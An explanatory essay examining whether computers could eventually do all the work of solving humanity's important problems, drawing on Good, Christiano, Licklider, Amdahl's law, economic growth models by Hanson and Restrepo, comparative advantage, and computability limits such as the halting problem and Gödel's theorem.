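# Whether computers could do all the work of solving humanity's important problems

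## The claim and the argument for it

For most of their history, computers did calculation and record-keeping for science, medicine, engineering and government, while people chose what to work on, had the ideas and judged the results. With artificial intelligence (AI), computers can also do tasks that used to need human thought, such as writing software, proving theorems or predicting how proteins interact. Some researchers expect computers to take on more of the work until none is left for people. Others hold that some of the work will always need a person, or that people will insist on keeping some of it.

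The exact claim is that no obvious barrier prevents computers from eventually contributing all of the effort of solving humanity's important problems. Small changes to this wording would make the claim much bolder.

Effort means all the work between noticing a problem and having a working solution. It includes choosing the problem, finding ideas, testing them, building things and checking that they work, but not merely wanting a solution. For example, a health ministry does some of the work when it compares malaria with tuberculosis and decides which to attack first.

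If computers did all the work of solving humanity's important problems, people would do none of it, whether the work is measured in hours, tasks or value. This is called full automation, and a single task that has to stay with people is enough to rule it out. Many forecasts are weaker. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, for instance, the economist Robin Hanson models an economy in which computers eventually do most jobs, which could still leave millions of people at work.

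Important problems include disease, hunger, energy supply, climate change, war and the open questions of basic science. Sports and contests don't count, because their point is that a person does them. The economist Daniel Susskind points out in *What will remain for people to do* that chess has become more popular since machines surpassed every human player. The likely reason is that spectators value human achievement, which a machine could not provide by playing better.

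"Eventually" sets no date, so the claim can still be true if a forecast of when it will happen is wrong. But it does not allow unlimited time or resources, so a method that would need more energy than the Sun will ever give off does not count.

A barrier is a reason why people must or will keep doing some part of the work. The lack of a machine for a task is not a barrier by itself, since every task that machines now do once lacked one. A barrier is obvious if experts already know of it and can support it with evidence.

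The claim that no obvious barrier is known is weaker than the claim that no barrier exists, because a barrier may exist that nobody has found. For some two thousand years geometers looked for a way to construct, with ruler and compass alone, a square equal in area to a given circle. The task was always impossible, but nobody proved it until Ferdinand von Lindemann did in 1882. The claim that computers will one day do all the work is stronger again, because it also requires somebody to build the machines, pay for them and have permission to use them. Susskind gives the example of robots that fold laundry more productively than people do, but which few people use because a human cleaner costs less.

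### Some terms from AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers, often many billions of them. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers, rather than programmers choosing them by hand. Training runs the model on one example after another, measures how far each output falls short, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Language models start by learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing.

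Further training then pushes models towards useful answers. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the method behind many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. The model writes attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. The method depends on verifiable feedback, meaning a fast and reliable test of whether an answer is right.

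An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps on its own, using tools such as code, web browsers or laboratory equipment. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent repairing a faulty program can run it, read the error message, change a line and repeat these steps until the program passes its tests.

Compute, the computing power used to train AI models, run them and test new ideas, limits how much work AI can do, because anyone with a trained model's files and enough hardware can run many copies at once. In *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) considers an AI that could replace a human engineer. The article's estimates of how many copies could run at once range from thousands to hundreds of millions. The range is so wide mostly because nobody knows much about what such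 a system would cost to run.

### Good and Christiano

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, described the idea in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. The company printed the lecture the next year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. After that, he wrote, "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines", and people would no longer need to work. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

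A later and much better known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who repeat the "last invention" phrase often leave out this condition.

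By definition, an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it could do all the intellectual work. The argument still needs support for the claim that people can build one. Good's opinion was that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, spending twice as much would probably make it ultraintelligent. He thought this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century, but it didn't. His guess about the method was more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network, a web of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells, that would learn language and meaning partly through reward and punishment, much as a child does. Today's leading models are artificial neural networks, and their training uses rewards, although they don't use the tiny radio transmitters he suggested for linking the units.

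The AI researcher Paul Christiano stated the claim in terms closer to those used here in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014). He predicted that AI would speed up economic growth, that human wages would fall very far, and that human values would stop being the only ones that shape the future. He called the fall in wages the most robust of these predictions. He thought machines would very likely eventually be able to match humans at every task. Some workers would earn more for a while because their skills complement the machines, but they are "a group that will shrink until it is eventually empty". Christiano compared them to horses, which were useful alongside carriages until engines replaced them.

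He allowed two exceptions. People may still want other people in distinctively human roles, and a society could keep human labour through a large coordinated effort, which he thought unlikely and undesirable. He stressed that he was describing what will have happened by the time AI can do everything, and that he was not predicting this would come soon. He gave hardly any argument for the assumption that AI will get that far, beyond saying that he knew of few serious objections.

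### Four premises

A fuller argument needs four premises:

1. Everything people do in solving problems is the processing of information plus physical action.
2. Computers and robots can do any such thing at least as well as people.
3. They can do it within real limits of data, compute, money and time.
4. No important problem requires a human contribution, and people will not reserve one for themselves.

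Premises 1 and 2 together mean that full automation is possible in principle. Adding premise 3 makes it possible in practice, and adding premise 4 means that nothing about the problems or human wishes keeps people at work. Showing that full automation will happen requires establishing all four. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The claim about obvious barriers is weaker, because it requires only that nobody can currently give a well-supported reason for rejecting any of the premises.

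Premise 1 can be read without committing to a theory of the mind. A scientist may have experiences that no machine has, but those experiences help to cure a disease only through what the scientist says, writes or does. A machine that produced the same words and movements would make the same contribution. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, similarly describes AI as the industrialisation of cognitive labour, which until recently came only from human brains and was therefore expensive and slow to scale up (Grace 2026). The hardest cases for the premise are tasks like comforting a dying patient, who may care whether the comforter really feels something. If so, the difficulty lies in what the patient wants, which premise 4 covers.

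In support of premise 2, AI Impacts (2022) argues that since humans exist, physical systems can do what humans do, and that there is little reason to think no system could do substantially better. Brains have handicaps that machines avoid, such as degrading after decades and having to contain their own repair mechanisms and blueprints. Engineers can also edit and duplicate artificial systems far more easily. AI Impacts concludes that superhuman AI is very likely physically possible, and that this strongly suggests people could feasibly build it. This last step is the least secure, because some physically possible things, such as stars, are things nobody can build.

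History gives premise 2 some further support. Economists once held that machines could do only "routine" tasks, whose rules people can spell out, and Susskind describes how machines went on to do other tasks as well. Chess is an example. In 1965 Good wrote that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy and people in imagination, but that much of the imagination in chess reduces to routine. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years afterwards, a person and a machine playing together could still beat a machine alone, but Susskind says it is now unclear whether the person adds anything. This is good evidence that the human contribution to a task can fall to nothing, but weak evidence about medicine or government, because chess has fixed rules and every game ends with an undisputed result.

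That difference also underlies an objection to premise 3. Salvaggio accepts that models have become much better at tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, but argues that this doesn't show they are advancing in the other abilities that research requires. If training works best where answers are easy to check, problems with slow or disputed results may lack the data to train on.

Money is another limit. Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron, and doubted that anyone would invest more than about £100 million before seeing the machine work. He was too pessimistic about funding. Susskind cites an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that investment in AI has reached ten times the budget of the Manhattan Project.

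A shortage of machines could keep people at work even if machines were better at everything. This is because of comparative advantage, the first reason Susskind gives for expecting some human work to remain. Suppose that in one hour a machine can analyse 100 tissue samples or write 10 case histories, while a person can do only one of either. In the time the machine takes to write a case history, it could have analysed 10 samples, whereas the person could have analysed only one. As long as machine time is scarce, it therefore makes sense to have the person write case histories. But the person's hour is worth only a tenth of a machine-hour, so if a machine-hour costs £1, nobody will pay the person more than 10 pence an hour. Susskind says the theory does not imply that people would earn enough to live on, and the reason for employing them weakens as machines get cheaper.

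The first half of premise 4 fails if some solution consists partly of something a person does. For example, a peace agreement may be worthless unless the people on both sides accept it. The second half fails if people could hand over a task but choose not to, whether from taste or because they think a human should make certain moral judgements. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* ("TAI" is short for transformative AI) disputes that the human share of labour will fall to zero, but it assumes AI that outperforms people at all cognitive and physical work. On that view, people would still have jobs even though machines could do everything, so the paper disagrees with premise 4 or with the economics of premise 3.

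### Three kinds of barrier

The barriers that critics have proposed fall into three kinds.

| Kind of barrier | What it is | Example | Premise it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier in principle | A reason why no computer could ever do some part of the work | A proof that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything a computer can calculate | 1 or 2, or the first half of 4 |
| Practical barrier | A shortage of data, computing power, money, equipment or time that keeps computers from doing work they could do in principle | Too few laboratory robots to run the experiments | 3 |
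| Chosen barrier | A law, custom or decision that reserves some of the work for people | A rule that only a doctor may prescribe a drug | The second half of 4 |

These barriers differ in how long they last. A single barrier in principle would mean that computers could never do all the work. A practical barrier refutes the claim that they could eventually do it only if the shortage behind the barrier is permanent, so the fact that AI cannot do something this year, or cannot do it cheaply, is only weak evidence against the claim. Barriers that people choose to impose, such as laws, already exist. Legislators can remove them or add new ones, so they are hard to forecast from facts about technology.

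### An example: developing a medicine

The development of a new medicine involves nearly every sort of work that the claim covers. In simplified form the steps are these:

1. Choosing the disease, and deciding what would count as a successful treatment.
2. Finding a target: working out what goes wrong in the body, and which molecule, usually a protein, a drug could act on.
3. Finding a candidate: designing or searching for a compound that acts on the target.
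4. Making the compound, and altering it until it is stable, absorbable and potent enough.
5. Testing it in cells and animals, for benefit and for harm.
6. Planning trials in humans, and getting the approval of regulators and ethics committees.
7. Running the trials: recruiting volunteers, obtaining their consent, giving the drug first to a few people and then to many, and recording what happens over months or years.
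8. Analysing the results, and deciding whether the drug is safe and effective enough to approve.
9. Manufacturing the drug and distributing it.
10. Treating patients: diagnosing them, prescribing the drug and watching for side effects that the trials missed.

Steps 2 and 3 largely involve processing information, and AI already contributes to them. AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that Qureshi lists among current AI's achievements, predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and other structures. Steps 4, 5 and 9 require physical work by people or robots. Step 1 requires a judgement about which suffering matters most, and the law generally gives people the final decision in steps 6, 8 and 10.

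Step 7 raises a separate difficulty, because a trial in humans needs human bodies however capable the machines become. A volunteer who swallows a pill and turns up for blood tests could be contributing effort or only taking part in an experiment that others carry out, depending on how one measures a contribution.

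## What it means to contribute a share of the effort

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described how he had spent his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He wanted to know what technical thinking consists of, hour by hour, and could find no study of it, so he observed himself. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise. No two experimenters had defined the noise level in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their results into a common form, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds.

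Licklider concluded that machines could do most of this preparation better than people. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. He accepted that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking, but he expected people and machines to work in partnership first, which might last 10 years or 500.

Licklider's record is rough and covers only one person, but it shows why a "share of the work" needs defining. If a machine had done the hours of converting data and Licklider only the few seconds of looking at the results, it is not obvious which of them would have done most of the work.

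### Four measures

Suppose that a review of the evidence on a malaria drug consists of 20 tasks, each of which would take a researcher working alone five hours. Software now does 19 of them, such as finding the trials and converting their results into common units, in a total of one hour, for £10. The researcher, who earns £40 an hour, still spends five hours on the last task, deciding what the evidence shows. Software's share of the effort varies widely across four reasonable measures.

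| Measure | What it counts | Researcher | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | Time each now spends on the review | 5 of 6 hours (83%) | 1 of 6 hours (17%) |
| Tasks completed | Steps that each finishes | 1 of 20 (5%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Economic value | What the buyer pays for each | £200 of £210 (95%) | £10 of £210 (5%) |
| Loss if one stops | Fall in output if the other carries on alone | 100% | 94% |

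The researcher does 5 per cent of the work measured by tasks and 95 per cent measured by value. The losses from removing each party add up to more than 100 per cent because each depends on the other. No review appears without the researcher, and removing the software raises the time a review takes from six hours to 100.

Each measure has a weakness. A count of tasks depends on how finely one divides the work. If deciding what the evidence shows counts as ten steps, the researcher's share rises from 5 to 34 per cent. Hours can mean the hours people and machines work now or the hours the job used to take, and by the second measure the software now does work that used to take 95 of the 100 hours. Value depends on prices, so an essential contribution can cost almost nothing. When an AI company reports how much of its code AI writes, the figure is close to a task count, which by itself is little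 evidence of how much faster the company works.

The measures also give different results for a volunteer in a drug trial. The volunteer gives a few hours, carries out none of the research tasks and receives a small fee, but the trial could not run without volunteers.

Under full automation, nothing would be lost if people stopped working, because they would already have stopped. But the fact that nothing would be lost if people stopped does not mean the work is fully automated, since people could still be working without affecting the result.

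### Amdahl's law

The gap between tasks and hours follows from an argument that Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made about machines. Some engineers hoped to build much faster computers by connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967) pointed out that about 40 per cent of the instructions in a typical program managed data, and that this housekeeping seemed to require doing one step at a time. A special-purpose machine might halve that share, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Amdahl estimated that the housekeeping alone would therefore limit the speedup to between five and seven times, however many processors did the rest.

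His paper contains no equations, but the argument fits in one line. Let a project originally take one unit of time. Computers take over tasks that used to fill a part *p* of that time, and do them *s* times as fast, so those tasks now take *p*/*s*. The other tasks still take 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* becomes very large, *p*/*s* shrinks to nothing and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*).

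| Part automated (*p*) | Speed-up if computers are 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Limit, however fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and computers now do 95 days' worth of that work a thousand times as fast. Their part takes about a tenth of a day, while people still need five days for the rest. Computers do 95 per cent of the original work, but people account for 98 per cent of the time the project now takes, so to anyone waiting for the result, it will look as though people do nearly everything.

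The last few per cent also matter far more than the earlier ones. Raising *p* from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the limit on the speedup five times as high, although computers take on only four more of the original hundred days. If *p* reaches 1, the limit disappears and the project speeds up by the full factor *s*.

Speeding up one popular task can do very little to speed up a whole project. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from hardware design. If producing candidate designs takes a fifth of a project's time, an AI that produces them 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast. According to the paper, some tasks in real work run side by side, so the total time depends on the longest chain of tasks that each have to wait for the one before, and on when people are available.

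The formula also assumes that the project stays the same. Licklider admitted that he had often chosen what to attempt based on whether the clerical work was manageable. If a computer had done that work, he might have tackled different problems as well as finished the old ones sooner.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's reasoning to people who direct AI agents. The person divides up the task, specifies what they want, checks the output and corrects mistakes. Liang supposes that in a fixed fraction of any task's decisions, the agent cannot guess what the person wants. If so, a task twice as large needs twice as much human effort. In a simulation where this fraction was 30 per cent, a much more capable agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but total human effort still grew in proportion to the size of the task.

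Liang acknowledges that this proportionality comes from the assumptions. Automatic tests can replace human checking, and an agent that learned a person's wishes during a task would need fewer instructions as it went on. If every kind of human involvement fell to zero per decision, the effort would stop growing with the size of the task. Amdahl's law and Liang's model therefore show how much remaining human work would slow things down, but not that any must remain.

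### Substitutes and complements

Whether computers make human work more or less valuable depends on how the two combine. Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if more of one makes the other more useful.

In one laboratory, people working alone could produce *H* results a day, and computers working alone could produce *C*. People and computers are substitutes there, and their total output is *H* + *C*. In another, they are complements, because every result needs some computing followed by some human judgement. Computers can do the computing for *C* results a day, and people can do the judging for *H*. One result takes 1/*C* + 1/*H* days, so daily output is 1/(1/*H* + 1/*C*), which is another form of Amdahl's law.

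The table keeps human capacity at *H* = 1 while computers improve. It assumes that each unit of human or computer capacity earns what one more unit would add to output, as in a competitive market.

| Computer capacity *C* | Output, substitutes | Human share of earnings | Output, complements | Human share of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 90% |
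| 99 | 100 | 1% | 0.99 | 99% |

As computers improve, people's share of earnings shrinks if human judgement and computing are substitutes, but rises towards 100 per cent if they are complements, because computing is plentiful and the supply of human judgement limits further results. People's total earnings then roughly quadruple, from 0.25 to 0.98, while their work stays the same.

Something similar has happened to arithmetic, which was once done by people whose job title was "computer". In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman points out that the world now does billions of times as much of this arithmetic, yet its value has not grown to billions of times those people's wages. Other kinds of work did not keep up, so extra arithmetic was worth less and less. Computers' share of the work fell when measured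 by value, even though it soared when measured by quantity. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, found that the share of American business income going to computers and other information technology rose to 4.3 per cent in the dot-com boom and then fell to 3.0 per cent, although the amount of computing power had grown enormously.

The same can happen within an occupation. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains that this is because radiologists do more than read scans. Automating three-quarters of a job's tasks can raise the pay for the rest, but automating all of them lowers the worker's pay. High pay for the last human tasks therefore does not mean they are safe from automation, and it gives companies a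 strong reason to automate them.

How much the last tasks hold back the rest depends on how well more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 if it can't make up for it at all, 0.5 in the laboratory with complements, and infinite for perfect substitutes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research in which AI can do a share α of the tasks and people concentrate on the others. If σ is below 1, even unlimited AI labour can raise output to at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the people would produce alone.

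With 95 per cent of tasks automated and σ = 0, that ceiling is 20 times, the same as under Amdahl's law. With σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the American economy, it is about 72 times. With σ = 0.61, which Tadepalli uses for AI research, it is about 2,200 times. A real project with limited compute would not reach these ceilings. But they differ so much that knowing the fraction of tasks left to people is not enough to estimate how far those tasks hold back the rest.

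Jones and Tonetti also calculated what would have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving. About 87 per cent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. In terms of Amdahl's law, most of the gain came from raising *p*, the share of the work that is sped up, rather than *s*, how much that share is sped up. The estimate is uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when.

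### Hanson's model

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson combines the two relationships. In his model, each job complements all the others, but within any job a computer can substitute for a person. People have a bigger advantage over computers in some jobs than in others. As computers get cheaper, they first take the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, then those where it is larger.

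As computers begin to take over jobs, wages rise at first, because each job that computers do cheaply makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, and people can move into those. Later, when computers do most jobs, people have few others to move to. An employer will pay a person no more than it costs to have a computer do the same work, so wages fall almost as fast as computer prices. Steadily rising wages today therefore don't rule out a steep fall later.

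In a simple version of the model, computer prices halve every two years, the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and general technology improves by 1 per cent a year. While people do all the work that needs intelligence, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines can replace them, it grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months. The main reason is that investors can build as many machine workers as they want, so the supply of workers no longer depends on human births.

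Hanson's prediction of falling wages depends on buyers not caring who does the work and on people's advantage over computers having a limit. Buyers might insist on some services from people, for instance because a human servant confers status. If such services keep a fifth of the weight that all labour used to have in production, the economy doubles every 27 months rather than every 18, and wages rise with it again. Wages can also keep rising if people's advantage grows without limit as jobs get harder.

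The growth figures are less reliable than this reasoning. They are based on the assumptions that computer prices keep halving and that investors can build machine workers instantly. Hanson also cited a projection from past growth that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened.

### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do every kind of valuable work if they have enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. The model is therefore not evidence that computers can do everything, but Restrepo uses it to work out what would be left for people if computers could.

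Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. The economy cannot keep expanding unless the amount of bottleneck work expands too, or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping a country secure. The economy can keep expanding while the amount of supplementary work stays the same and its price stays moderate. He suggests crafts, literature, hospitality and the work of judges as examples of this second kind.

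Computers eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone did one kind, the amount done would stay the same while everything else grew, and this would limit the economy more and more. At some point it would be worth using compute for that work too. Supplementary work doesn't limit the economy in this way, so people alone may continue to do some of it.

After that, output depends on people and compute in a new way. In the special case where all work is bottleneck work, the formula is

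output = *A* × (*Q* + the compute needed to replace all human workers)

where *Q* is the economy's compute and *A* is a constant. People and computers have become substitutes. A worker is worth the compute that the worker's labour saves, and pay for supplementary work cannot rise above that level either, because employers would then automate it.

The human part of the sum stays fixed while *Q* grows, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does at most about 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that the economy's computers might eventually do 10⁵⁴. Ten billion brains would then supply about one part in 10²⁶ of the total. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that in the world of his model "we would not be missed".

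By the fourth measure, the human share is then almost zero, even though people may still work full days. Most of the problems that matter here, such as disease, hunger, energy and basic science, would count as bottleneck work, so computers would be working on all of them. People could still add a little to what the computers do. The model therefore doesn't imply full automation, even though it assumes that computers can do everything.

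### Comparative advantage when compute is cheap

Comparative advantage is the usual reason for thinking that people would go on working in such a world. In the example of the tissue samples and case histories, the person had work only because the machine's time was worth more elsewhere. A resource's opportunity cost is what it could have achieved in its best other use. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies this idea to radiology, where compute spent on a radiologist's wider duties could have diagnosed thousands of scans instead. Computers therefore might not do all the work even if they could.

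In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith uses the principle of comparative advantage to argue that people might always have plentiful, well-paid jobs, however good AI becomes. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that the principle rests on simplifying assumptions that fail once AI is strong enough. The most important assumption here is that machine time stays scarce.

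In the earlier example a machine-hour cost £1 and nobody would pay the person more than 10 pence an hour. If the price of a machine-hour falls to a penny, the most anyone will pay the person falls to a tenth of a penny. According to a reply to a reader on Noahpinion, cheaper machines do not lower the opportunity cost, which depends on what else the machines could be doing. This is correct but incomplete. If valuable new uses for compute appeared as fast as new computers, a machine-hour could still be worth £1, and the person could still earn 10 pence an hour.

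But the most valuable uses of compute run out. Once computers have read all the scans, for example, the next hour of compute goes to something less valuable, so the opportunity cost falls as compute becomes abundant. Hanson's and Restrepo's models differ in how far it falls. Hanson assumes that each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before, so its value keeps falling, and wages fall with it. In Restrepo's model, output eventually grows in proportion to compute, so the value of a unit levels off at *A*, and wages level off too. In that case, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI could do their work, though their share of the total shrinks toward zero.

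Restrepo's comforting result requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources, so it may fail if people and computers also compete for land or energy. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that AI able to replace people in every task could push wages below what a person needs to stay alive. Comparative advantage would not prevent that, and *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that it does not guarantee enough jobs either.

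Shulman's estimates suggest how abundant machine labour could become. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which costs a fraction of a cent an hour. If computers became as efficient as brains, and people captured 5 to 10 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, there would be enough energy to run the equivalent of 50,000 human brains for every living person. An employer could then hire a first-rate machine expert for about a cent an hour. Nobody has built computers that efficient, so these are estimates of what physics may allow rather than predictions.

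Even a wage of zero might then be too high, because working with a person also takes time. In the example, the machine writes a case history in six minutes and the person takes an hour. If the machine needs more than six minutes to brief the person and check the result, it saves time by doing the job itself. Other machines may also have to wait an hour for something they could have had in six minutes. Comparative advantage in its simple form leaves out the time spent briefing, checking and waiting, and the faster and cheaper machines become, the less of that time it takes to outweigh what the person adds.

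Someone might still write case histories after that point because patients prefer it, a law requires it, or the writer enjoys the work. The human share measured in hours would then be above zero, so full automation would not have happened. But if the writer did it only for enjoyment, stopping would not make anyone's treatment worse.

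## Whether any problem people can solve is beyond computers

The main reason to think computers could solve any problem people can is that brains, as far as biologists can tell, are physical systems. Critics have argued against this reasoning since at least 1961, drawing on logic, biology and the theory of computation.

### The emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), gives the reasoning three premises and a conclusion:

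1. The brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. Emulating it would produce AI.
4. Therefore, unless a "defeater" intervenes, there will be AI before long.

AI here means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" means within centuries. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to roughly reproduce its behavior.

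Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing from biology that every organ, including the brain, seems to consist of parts that obey natural laws and affect one another lawfully. For the second, he argues that a machine consists entirely of small-scale physical processes, which a computer can simulate as closely as anyone likes. The third is almost true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour.

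A defeater is anything that stops people or other intelligent systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers mentions lack of interest, deliberate prevention, and disasters such as nuclear war. A law against brain emulation would therefore not refute the argument, since people would still have the ability, but a proof that no machine can do what a brain does would refute it.

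The second premise is the least secure. Its strongest support is a principle proposed by the physicist David Deutsch, that a universal computer (a quantum computer, for quantum systems) can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith object in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that this principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and that simulating a brain this way would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. Chalmers's argument requires much less, because the simulation only has to approximate behaviour. If behaviour depends mainly on which neurons fire and how strongly they are connected, most of the detail about particles is irrelevant, but nobody yet knows how much detail is enough.

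Copying a brain is also only one way to match its abilities. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of Landgrebe and Smith's earlier book, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the steps, from simulation, which only has to reproduce the results. A calculator and a child both work out that 7 × 8 is 56, but in different ways. Computers don't even need to simulate people to take over their work. A program that finds a good malaria drug has done the job even if no chemist would have picked that drug.

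Chalmers's second argument does not depend on copying brains. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so he argues that people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He accepts that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat. Luck is hard to rule out because anyone who asks about it must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however unlikely that was.

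### Limits that apply to every computer

Some problems are beyond any computer. Suppose a programmer claims to have written Checker, a program that reads any other program and reports whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which runs Checker on Contrary's own code, then stops if Checker reports that it will run for ever and runs for ever if Checker reports that it will stop. Checker is wrong either way, so no such program can always be right. Alan Turing proved a version of this in 1936. Problems that no program can answer correctly in every case are called undecidable.

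A computer could solve other problems, but perhaps not in any reasonable time. Suppose a van delivering vaccines has to visit 5 towns by the shortest route and return to the start. There are only 12 routes to compare. With 25 towns there are about 3 × 10²³, and a computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about 10 million years. Methods that avoid checking every route often find the shortest one through thousands of towns, but nobody has found a method that is fast for every large map. The problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for all its cases would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

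It is less settled how slow the best methods must be. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists AI-generated candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how quickly the time needed must grow as problems get larger. Refuting it would not by itself make NP-hard problems easy.

A third limit is computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if there is no shortcut to its later stages. Suppose a row of 0s has a single 1 in the middle, and a fixed rule makes each new row from the one above. A digit takes its left neighbour's previous value if the digit and its right neighbour were both 0, and the opposite value otherwise. Leaving out the outer 0s, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The digits in the middle column follow no obvious pattern. If the process is irreducible, finding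 the millionth row takes about as much computing as working through all the rows before it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, argues that many natural systems are irreducible, and that people and AI are equally unable to "jump ahead" of them.

The same is true of the other two limits. A mathematician cannot reliably tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, and a dispatcher with a map is no better than a computer at finding the shortest route through 25 towns. According to *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, even choosing a rational action, given a description of the situation, is intractable in some cases. People still get by in daily life, so they must be solving easier cases or settling for answers that are good enough, and computers can do that too.

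Limits that people and computers share therefore reduce the number of problems that get solved, but not the proportion of the work that computers could do. If 30 of 100 important problems were beyond everyone, computers could still do all the work of solving the other 70. Genewein and colleagues make the related point that AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent, and might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate.

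For a limit to apply to computers but not to people, solving problems would have to involve something useful that people do and that no program could do by any method. The difference would also have to affect the results. To keep people at work forever, the limit would have to apply to every other kind of machine people could build.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can do something computers cannot. His argument relies on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer can use to derive theorems. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence, G, that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. A consistent system cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas argued that a person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, while a machine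 that works by the system's rules can never prove it. Since he thought this applied to every machine, he concluded that no machine is equal to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

But Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if the system is consistent*, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. It may be reasonable to claim this knowledge for ordinary arithmetic. But a system that captured everything a mathematician would ever accept would be far too complicated for the mathematician to check, and since mathematicians make mistakes, it might well be inconsistent. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) notes that Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman were both concerned about assuming that people are infallible.

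A well-known reply applies the argument to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. This does not show that everyone else is cleverer than Lucas.

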